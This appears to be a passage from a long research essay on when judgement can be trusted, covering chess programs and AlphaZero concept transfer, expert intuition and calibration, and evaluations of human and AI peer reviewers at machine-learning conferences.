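Researchers can turn off search in a chess program, which they can't do in a person, and see how well it plays by trained recognition alone. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* includes this test of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained through self-play. In a tournament between programs, Leela was rated 2418 when it chose moves using only its value network, and 2858 with 400 steps of search per move. Trained recognition was enough to play strong chess, but search still added a great deal. By the Elo formula, the version with search should score about 0.93 points per game against the version without it.

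Better judgement can also make up for less search. Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess from self-play and beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, in a 2017 match. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. De Groot's masters similarly found better moves without examining more of them. But Stockfish adopted a neural network for evaluation in 2020 and now leads again. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026.

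A value network's evaluations are forecasts for the kind of games it learned from, and they can be wrong for other players. An evaluation of 0.5 that is correct for two programs can be misleading for two club players. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* examined positions that Stockfish rates as equal, covering about 16 million occurrences in human games. In some of these positions, one side consistently did better than expected from the players' ratings, perhaps because the other side could hold the balance only by finding moves that people tend to miss.

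### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A program's judgement would be more useful to people if they could learn it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be read from AlphaZero's internal activity, although it had never trained on a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different grandmaster-level network and detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. Its deeper layers seem to rely on something that people have no names for.

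In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such unnamed concepts and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They began with pairs of move sequences, one that AlphaZero preferred and one that it had considered but rated lower. For each pair, they looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that scored higher along the preferred sequence and used as few internal features as possible.

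They then kept only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if examples of it helped another AI system play similar positions, and new if it captured information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one example, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which was the only way to keep its advantage.

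The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Schut and colleagues reported in the 2023 preprint how often each grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, which would happen about one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse. But each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles across the three stages, so the percentages are based on small samples. The fourth grandmaster's gain looks like a single extra puzzle, from 6 of 16 to 7 of 16. There was also no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or just that this test rewarded surprising moves. The score measured agreement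 with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable proxy for good chess because AlphaZero is so strong, but the study didn't test whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

It is still encouraging that examples alone may have improved the judgement of top chess players. Nobody had to turn the concepts into rules first, and Schut and colleagues say that naming them would risk oversimplifying them.

### What research and code lack

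Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to test whether a concept is useful there than at the frontier of science or medicine. The rules define winning, so the network trains on the outcome it is supposed to predict. A model that judges research usually has to learn from a proxy, such as acceptance or citations. Code is closer to chess because tests can run in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a change made the software harder to maintain.

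The strength of a chess position also stays the same from year to year, whereas a research idea that was original in 2024 may be routine in 2026. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set two conditions for trusting intuition, a regular environment and good feedback, and chess meets both unusually well.

A chess program can also try different moves from the same position as often as necessary. Nobody can run a research project a hundred times from the same starting point to check whether an estimate of a 70% chance of success was right. Anyone training a model on research outcomes would have one result per project, often after years, and none for projects that never got funding.

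Self-play can even test moves that the program would normally reject. A program that always played its highest-rated move might never correct a rating that was too low for another move, so developers add some randomness during training. *Beyond Search-Imitation* adds more when the network's prediction of the result is less certain. To get the same kind of evidence about its reviewers, a funding body would have to pay for some of the proposals they rejected.

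## When does experience produce judgement that can be trusted?

Wine judges, art experts and chess players can all have decades of experience, but only chess players have records that clearly show how skilled they have become. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out when experience produces skill. They came from rival schools of psychology and expected to disagree.

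Klein had studied fire commanders, who have to act too quickly to compare options. He found that they usually thought of only one plan, not two as he had first guessed. They imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem. Others in his school studied nurses who could tell that newborns in intensive care were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how they knew until researchers questioned them about particular cases. Some of the signs they had used were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

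Kahneman and others in his research tradition looked for errors in judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident. He called this feeling the illusion of validity.

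Both men accepted the definition of intuition given by Herbert Simon, who had run the chess memory experiments. A cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. A nurse recognises an infection much as anyone recognises that a friend looks tired.

If that is right, skilled intuition needs two conditions. The situation must contain cues that indicate what will happen, even if nobody can name them, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses. But a trader is unlikely to be able to predict from public information which stock will rise, because any public sign of a rise would already have raised the price. Both conditions can hold even when the outcome is uncertain. A good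 poker player loses many hands, but her judgement of which bets are favourable can still improve with practice.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

People who lack the relevant skill still have intuitions, and these feel no different from skilled ones. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, whatever its quality, so weak, repetitive evidence can be very convincing, as it was with van Meegeren's Emmaus picture. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time.

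People can also carry their confidence from a task they have mastered to one they haven't. Kahneman and Klein call skill at some parts of a job but not others "fractionated expertise", and they think most experts have it. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

They took the idea partly from Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, who had sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed.

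- *Good performance:* livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts.
- *Poor performance:* stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Most of the professions that did badly predict human behaviour, while most that did well deal with objects or formal problems. Shanteau thought this explained why researchers disagreed about experts. Those who studied decisions had mostly chosen fields like clinical psychology, and those who studied thinking, fields like physics.

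### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Practice can make judgement worse when the feedback is misleading, as it is in environments the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls "wicked". His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease.

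A calibration test would not have exposed the doctor whose hands gave patients the typhoid he predicted. If he had put each patient's chance of typhoid at 80% and had infected 80% of them, his forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated. Funding bodies run a milder version of this risk, since the projects they favour may succeed partly because of the money.

Feedback can also be accurate but incomplete. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers learn how the people they hired perform, but not how the people they rejected would have performed. If a manager hires 20 of 100 applicants and 16 do well, that looks like good judgement. But if 64 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well, the manager could have hired at random with the same result.

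### Why a model of a clinician can beat the clinician

Inconsistency makes even well-informed judgement less accurate. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this on 29 clinicians. They read personality-test profiles from a pool of 861 patients and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic, a diagnosis that other people had already made independently. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then used those weights to predict the diagnoses of new patients. The model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on.

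The model could outperform the clinician without any extra information because it applied the same weights every time, while the clinician might judge the same profile differently on different days. The formula that linked wine judges' validity to their reliability also gives the possible gain here. If a clinician has a validity of 0.30 and a reliability of 0.50, a model that captured the clinician's stable opinions exactly would have a validity of 0.30/√0.50, or about 0.42.

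Such a model also loses any insight that fixed weights can't express, such as knowing that a high score on one scale matters only when another is low. It beats the clinician when it gains more accuracy from removing the noise than it loses with the insight. Averaging several of the clinician's verdicts on the same profile would reduce the noise and keep the insight, but it would take much more of his time.

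Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because models that aren't based on the judge's own decisions can also outperform the judge. Dawes, in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, describes a formula that gave equal weight to graduate applicants' test scores, grades and the selectivity of their previous college. Its scores correlated 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgement. For noise alone to explain that gap, the committee's reliability would have to be only about 0.16, so the committee probably also gave the wrong weight to some of the evidence. The comparison may be unfair to the committee, though, because faculty could rate only admitted students, and the committee had already rejected the applicants it thought weakest.

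Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with a formula or other mechanical rule. The rule was more accurate in 63 studies, the people were more accurate in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) also found that models of judges outperformed the judges themselves, both novices and experts. Most of the tasks in the review had weak cues, which people find hard to detect and use consistently, so Kahneman and Klein don't conclude that people are inept. They think people do learn strong, simple cues with enough experience and prompt feedback.

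### Scoring a judge without knowing the answers

Goldberg could compare clinicians with known diagnoses, but nobody has an equivalent for wine or for most research papers. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure for such cases in 2003, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, which needs only a judge's repeated scores on the same items:

CWS = discrimination between different cases / inconsistency on the same case

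Suppose a reviewer reads three papers twice and scores the first 9 and 7, the second 6 and 4, and the third 3 and 1. The average scores are 8, 5 and 2, and their variance is 9. The usual calculation multiplies this variance by the number of readings, which gives 18 for discrimination. The variance within each pair of scores is 2, so the index is 18/2 = 9. With enough papers, random scores would give an index of about 1.

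Suppose another reviewer ranks the papers backwards, giving the best paper 1 and 3, the middle one 4 and 6, and the worst 7 and 9. Her index is also 9. Someone who scored papers by their length would get the same index if the lengths produced the same scores. A low index is good evidence that a judge lacks skill, but a high one can't show that the judge is responding to quality. An AI reviewer's index is especially easy to inflate, because setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the inconsistency without improving the reviewer's taste.

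The index does reflect some skill. In one experiment, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from several distances, and researchers calculated the index from how far each ball travelled. The golfers' rankings on the index and on accuracy had a correlation of 0.68, although the calculation didn't use the position of the target. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. Ranking the golfers by how close they came to the group's average shot gave a higher correlation with accuracy, 0.89. But golfers' errors tend to cancel out because they can all see the target, while reviewers may share a mistaken idea of what makes a paper good, which averaging wouldn't correct.

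### Weather forecasters and their probabilities

Weather forecasters are the standard example of professionals whose probabilities can be trusted. They make forecasts every day and find out within a day or so whether they were right. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities ("reliable" is the meteorologists' word for calibrated). According to Larrick and Feiler, when these forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

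*Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) describes an earlier experiment that shows how narrow the skill can be. The researchers collected 771 sets of forecasts from 14 forecasters in St. Louis over one winter. Each set included the average chance of rain at a point in the area and the chance of rain somewhere in the area. The researchers checked these forecasts against 20 rain gauges.

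The single-point forecasts were well calibrated. The average forecast differed by only 0.002 from the observed frequency of 0.227. Always forecasting 23% would have matched that average too, but these forecasts were also close to the observed frequencies at most probability levels. The forecasters were slightly underconfident, with low forecasts a little too high and high forecasts a little too low.

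Their forecasts for the whole area were much worse. On average they gave a 0.240 chance of rain somewhere in the area, but it rained 0.332 of the time. Rain at any one point counts as rain in the area, so the chance for the area can't be lower than the chance at any point within it. Yet the forecasters gave a lower figure on 59 occasions, and on 689 they repeated their highest single-point figure.

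The forecasters and the weather were the same for both questions, so neither can explain the difference. Practice is a likely explanation. Their official job was to predict rain at a point, and they normally checked those predictions against one gauge, so they had little chance to learn how often rain fell elsewhere in the area. Some may also have misunderstood the unfamiliar question, although Winkler and Murphy had given them written definitions.

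Even daily feedback doesn't guarantee calibration. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places over 14 months. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. But when the channel's same-day forecast gave a 20% chance of rain, as it did almost 5,000 times, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

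Software was probably part of the cause. The forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy", and a program adjusted the percentage to match. The program seems to have treated all chances below about 30% as much the same, so a forecaster could learn a lot about the weather without the published percentages improving.

### Does the theory predict anything?

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions fit these results well, but fitting results that are already known is easy. Researchers sometimes judge how predictable a field is by how well its experts perform. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein infer from this consistent failure that such events can't be forecast. That may be true, but if the experts' failure is used as evidence that politics is unpredictable, it can't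 also be used to test whether unpredictability causes experts to fail.

A better test measures predictability separately, for example by seeing how well a statistical model does with the same information. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, analysed forecasts of temperature and rain and found that the predictability of the task was an excellent guide to forecasters' accuracy. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. This supports the theory, but only within weather forecasting, where experts do well anyway.

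Other cases fit the theory less well. Kahneman and Klein say that baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, but were still too impressed by players' looks. This is consistent with the theory, which says only that skill will "eventually" develop in people with enough talent. Livestock judges pose the opposite problem, since grading a bull by eye seems a lot like grading a wine. Someone could reply that weighing the meat eventually shows whether the judge was right, but that would be another explanation found after the result was known.

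Some of the evidence for skilled professions is also weak. Klein's school usually identifies experts by asking their colleagues. Burgman and McBride asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts agreed about who was best, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly.

It would be fairer to rate a field before looking at its results. The table below gives rough ratings for five fields, but the evidence on wine, authentication and chess is already known, so only the ratings for research and code can serve as predictions.

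| Field | Validity of cues | Speed of feedback | Completeness of feedback | Cases a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Fair for bad wines, weak for fine grades | Minutes for other judges' opinions, but no true score | Low, because judges seldom learn that they have contradicted themselves | Thousands |
| Authentication | Mixed, because forgers copy the cues | Years or decades, if ever | Very low, especially for wrongly rejected works | Many genuine works, few known forgeries |
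| Chess | Strong | Seconds with a program, hours without | High, because players can also check the moves they rejected | Thousands of games |
| Research | Strong for some errors, weak for later influence | Days for some errors, years for influence | Low, because many rejected projects never happen | Hundreds |
| Code | Strong for many bugs, weaker for ease of maintenance | Seconds for tests, months or years for maintenance | Medium, because nobody sees how rejected changes would have worked out | Thousands |

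An AI model may have read far more papers and code than any person, but only the cases where it also learned the outcome count towards trustworthy judgement.

If the theory is right, experienced reviewers of research should be better at finding errors than at predicting a paper's influence, and programmers should be better at spotting bugs than at predicting which changes will be hard to maintain. Both groups should also be more overconfident about the long-term outcomes, which they seldom get to check. It would be strong evidence against the theory if reviewers could predict influence as well as they find errors without ever learning how the papers they judged turned out.

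## Do the scores of peer reviewers, human and AI, mean what they say?

Machine-learning conferences are a good place to test reviewers of research, because some publish every score and one has twice asked separate committees to judge the same papers. The scores also have definitions. On the 2021 NeurIPS review form, 8 out of 10 meant a clear accept, in the top half of accepted papers, and a confidence of 5 out of 5 meant the reviewer was "absolutely certain". Most studies judge AI reviewers against human scores like these, so it matters how good the human scores are.

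### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process and the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat in 2021 with 882 papers, in which the committees did not know about the experiment.

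| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The 2021 committees look slightly more consistent, but 118 of the 882 papers count as agreements only because their authors withdrew both copies after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed 26.6% of the time, which is 31% less often than random committees with the same acceptance rates would have. The reduction was the same in the earlier year. Both committees would probably have rejected most of the withdrawn papers, so the fair figure for 2021 is between 23.0%, which counts them all as agreements,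 and 26.6%.

A paper accepted by one committee in 2021 therefore had about a 49% chance of being accepted by a second, and a rejected paper had a 15% chance. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. Most accepted papers are presented as posters, and a few are chosen for a talk or a "spotlight". One committee chose 29 papers for these honours and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts.

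Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed the other committee's reviews to the senior reviewers who had handled the disputed papers. In 48% of the replies, the senior reviewers said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. They stood by their own committee in 45% and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. Some disputes had a factual cause, such as an error in a proof that only one committee had noticed.

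Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model that splits each 2014 score into the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After removing harshness, they found that shared quality and individual opinion each made up about half of the variation. On that model, two reviewers' scores should correlate at 0.50, which Cortes and Lawrence treat as consistent with the 0.55 they observed between committees. But each committee's score was an average of about three reviews, and by the Spearman-Brown formula such averages should correlate at 0.75. Wine judges showed the same pattern, agreeing more within a panel than across panels. Reviewers of the same paper discuss it, which may make their scores agree more with each other but not with another committee's.

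The gap between a correlation of 0.75 and one of 0.55 matters to authors. If scores follow a bell curve and a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, a second committee would keep about 64% of the accepted papers at 0.75, but only 51% at 0.55. The actual share was close to 51%.

### What the scores predicted

Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the 2014 papers had seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

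They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would lead us to expect this, since reviewers seldom get feedback about a paper's later influence. But the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores shrinks any correlation. Citations are also only a proxy, since they depend on a topic's popularity as well as the quality of the work.

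The reviewers' confidence scores predicted citations better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.25 among accepted papers. That is odd, because the confidence score is supposed to describe how well the reviewer understood the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations. In support, they found a correlation of 0.39 between the two committees' confidence scores for the same paper, although the reviewers were different people. So the confidence score seems to have partly measured the paper as well as the reviewer.

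### Has reviewing become noisier?

Newer estimates of reviewer noise come from statistical models of published scores instead of second committees. *The Review Lottery* (2026) checks one such method against both NeurIPS experiments. Its simulation with three reviewers per paper matches the disagreement seen in the 2021 experiment.

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, modelled the first-round ratings at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Between 2023 and 2027, the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458, and the estimated correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19. The model predicts that if ICLR reran its 2027 conference with new reviewers and accepted 32% of papers, 47% of the originally accepted papers would be accepted again, compared with 56% for 2023 and 32% if papers were chosen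 at random.

Careless reviewing doesn't seem to be the cause, at least up to 2025. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much in 2025 as in 2023, but scores varied less from one paper to another. The share of ratings that were an 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and by 2025 six ratings in ten were a 5 or a 6, just below or above the acceptance threshold. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether there were fewer outstanding papers or whether reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8.

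The scale itself caused more error in 2027. ICLR cut the number of possible ratings from six to four, and papers had about three reviews each instead of four. In the simulation, 21% of papers then had an average score exactly at the acceptance cutoff, and the model chose among them at random. The simulated list of accepted papers got worse by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027, and the coarser scale and missing reviews accounted for 4.7 of those points.

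Authors might be able to supply some of the missing information. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites a study of ICML, a third large machine-learning conference, in which authors ranked their own submissions. Adjusting the review scores to fit these rankings gave better estimates of the scores the papers would receive on average. The adjustment reduces noise, but it still estimates reviewers' opinions.

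### How AI reviewers use the scale

Many recent studies of AI reviewers use papers from ICLR 2026 because they are too new for the models to have seen in training. But the reviews from that year were not all written by humans. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. A model that agrees with ICLR 2026's reviewers may therefore be agreeing partly with other models.

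Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave 165 of these papers to two models with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average score of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. Both models, working from the text alone, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2.

A narrow range wouldn't matter if the small differences within it reflected quality, but the two models' scores correlated only weakly with human ones. Subtracting a couple of points from each score would make the scores look less generous without separating the good papers from the bad.

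Stronger models do better. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three of them on 300 ICLR 2026 papers: 100 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 selected for oral presentation. The table gives the median scores.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
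| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but none rated oral presentations significantly above posters. Gemini's extra two points are a calibration problem, which is easy to correct. Not separating orals from posters is a discrimination problem, but it isn't clear how much it should count against the models. The human scores in the table helped to decide which papers became orals, so they were bound to track the result. And at NeurIPS in 2021, a second human committee could hardly reproduce the first committee's choice of top papers.

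AI reviewers also state more confidence than people do. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. Most of the models' confidence scores were 0.3 to 0.8 points above the human ones on a 5-point scale, and a model that gave harsh ratings could still be more confident than people. Llama-3.3-70B's ratings were 1.5 to 2.4 points above the human average, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4's were about half a point below it at ICLR.

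*PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with five models and 1,000 papers, and calls the models overconfident. But a model can be more confident than a human reviewer without being overconfident, because it could in principle have better grounds for its verdict. To show overconfidence, we would have to check how often verdicts are right at each level of confidence, and "4 out of 5" doesn't specify a probability to check.

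Żurawicki and colleagues also measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with ICLR reviewers was 0.36 for GPT-5, the best model, and 0.14 for DeepSeek-V3. Agreement among the human reviewers was fairly low too, at 0.34, so GPT-5 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

### Turning scores into probabilities

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI scores predict acceptance, using 252 accepted and 252 rejected papers from ICLR 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC (the AUC described earlier) of 0.71, which means it would score a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 71% of the time.

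A score of 5 out of 10 is not a probability, so Macharla Vasu and colleagues converted the scores with Platt scaling. The method takes its name from John Platt, who also corrected reviewers' scores as a NeurIPS chair in 2006. It turns a score *s* into a probability *p* with the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*as* + *b*)))

The numbers *a* and *b* are chosen to fit papers whose outcomes are already known. Suppose the best fit is *a* = 0.7 and *b* = −3.3. Each extra point then roughly doubles the odds of acceptance, and scores of 4, 5 and 6 become probabilities of 38%, 55% and 71%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the papers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had tested every paper.

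Changing *b* corrects a model that is too generous or too harsh overall, and changing *a* corrects one that exaggerates or understates the differences between papers. But as long as *a* is positive, a higher score gives a higher probability, so the papers stay in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it remains 0.71. Two papers that scored 5 will both get 55%, even if one is much better than the other.

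After rescaling, the Brier score was 0.215 for Sonnet, 0.238 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.243 for GPT-5.5. Guessing 50% for every paper scores 0.250. If the rescaled forecasts are well calibrated, their typical distance from 50% is the square root of the improvement over 0.250, which is about 19 points for Sonnet and 8 points for GPT-5.5. A typical GPT-5.5 forecast is therefore around 42% or 58%, which is little help to an editor.

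Sonnet's result looks better when compared with how well human committees agree. It predicted ICLR's decisions about as well as one NeurIPS committee's decisions in 2021 would have predicted the other's on the same papers. With withdrawn papers excluded and acceptances and rejections weighted equally, the NeurIPS prediction would have had an AUROC of about 0.66 and a best possible Brier score of about 0.22. The comparison is rough because the conferences differ and a committee's detailed scores would reveal more than its accept-or-reject decisions.

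Sonnet may also have had an unfair advantage. Alharbi points out that for rejected ICLR 2026 papers, the public version is the one reviewers saw, but for accepted papers it is the final version, which the authors could revise after reading the reviews. Unless researchers recover the original submissions, a model may get credit for detecting improvements that the reviewers had asked for. Alharbi searched the Internet Archive for the original versions of accepted papers and found only 16.

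The 71% in the example also depends on the equal mix of accepted and rejected papers. At a conference that accepts 32% of papers, correcting for the base rate would reduce it to about 54%.

### The penalty for hedging

Macharla Vasu and colleagues mainly tested whether writing style affects the scores. They used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite every paper in a more confident style and in a more hedged one, telling it not to change the claims or evidence. AI reviewers then scored each version separately. The table gives the results for four of the six models tested, counting any score above 4.5 as an acceptance.

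| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because the models don't always give the same paper the same score. Another pair of rewrites by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in the style of native and non-native English speakers, gives an idea of how many. These styles had no consistent effect on overall ratings, but Sonnet still accepted one version and rejected the other for 16% of papers, about equally often in each direction. Confident and hedged versions received different verdicts for somewhat more papers, 24%, but nearly all of those reversals favoured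 the confident version.

Hedging accounted for most of the drop in scores. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, scores fell for all three models they tested, but removing emphatic words such as "clearly" lowered only Sonnet's scores. Sonnet gave the original papers 4.68 on average, the confident versions 4.58 and the hedged versions 4.17, so exaggerating certainty would not raise a paper's score from Sonnet. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, so an ordinary "may" or "suggests" probably has a much smaller effect.

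In ordinary papers, hedging may signal weak evidence, so a reviewer could reasonably take it into account. Here the evidence was the same in both versions, yet all six models also gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness and evidence. A reviewer with this bias penalises authors for being open about their uncertainty. Platt scaling can't remove the bias because it uses only the score, and a strong paper with many hedges can get the same score as a weaker one without them.

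Human reviewers may have related biases. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a small experiment that found preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when its English sounds less native.

### Agreeing with reviewers and being right about papers

Sonnet beats human reviewers on one measure, but that may not make it a better reviewer. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper and measured how close it came to the average of the others. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the human reviewers scored 0.835 and Sonnet 0.882. Individual human scores are noisy, so a reviewer who gave every paper a typical score might also come closer to the average than most people do.

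AI reviewers can also be very consistent. *APRES* (2026) imitated the NeurIPS experiments with committees of language models and found that these committees could disagree much less than the human ones had. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, like those of the AI judges that favoured answers in one position. Cortes and Lawrence prefer inconsistent errors to consistent ones, because then the same kind of paper doesn't lose every time. A conference that relied on a single model would give up that protection, and the harm would be greater if every conference used the same model.

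Discussion can also make human reviewers agree more without making their judgments better. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied to their reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar score changes without adding information about the papers. Agreement still rose to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Authors' real replies may correct reviewers' mistakes, so the actual selection could have improved. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, however, discussion barely raised the correlation between the two committees' scores, from 0.575 to 0.586.

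Planting errors in papers is one way to test whether reviewers are right without relying on other reviewers. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 papers, for example by changing a figure in the abstract so that it contradicted the results. Qwen and Pixtral found 12.1% of them, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper. Supplying the paper's figures made the models less likely to find errors and led them to give higher scores. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the models had never received.

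These two models are well behind the best available. Alharbi also did not give the altered papers to human reviewers, so the results don't show that people would have done better. Planted errors test only the part of reviewing that has a right answer, not the judgement of whether the research was worth doing.

### Trials at real conferences

Conferences have begun to try AI reviewing on live submissions. At ICLR 2025, reviewers could receive AI feedback on their reviews, and according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, 27% of them revised their assessments.

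AAAI, a large general AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting and had an AI system write a review of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took less than a day and cost less than $1 a paper. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn, using tools to run code and search the web, and then criticised and revised its own draft. Human reviewers still assessed every paper, and everyone could see which review came from the AI.

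The organisers collected 5,834 survey responses, in which respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and overemphasised minor problems. About 47% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI had found something that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed something that a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

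The volunteers who responded knew which reviews the AI had written, so their responses measure how useful they found the reviews, not how often the reviews were right. The trial couldn't test calibration either, because the organisers had the system leave out scores and recommendations. That was probably sensible given how AI reviewers use the scale.

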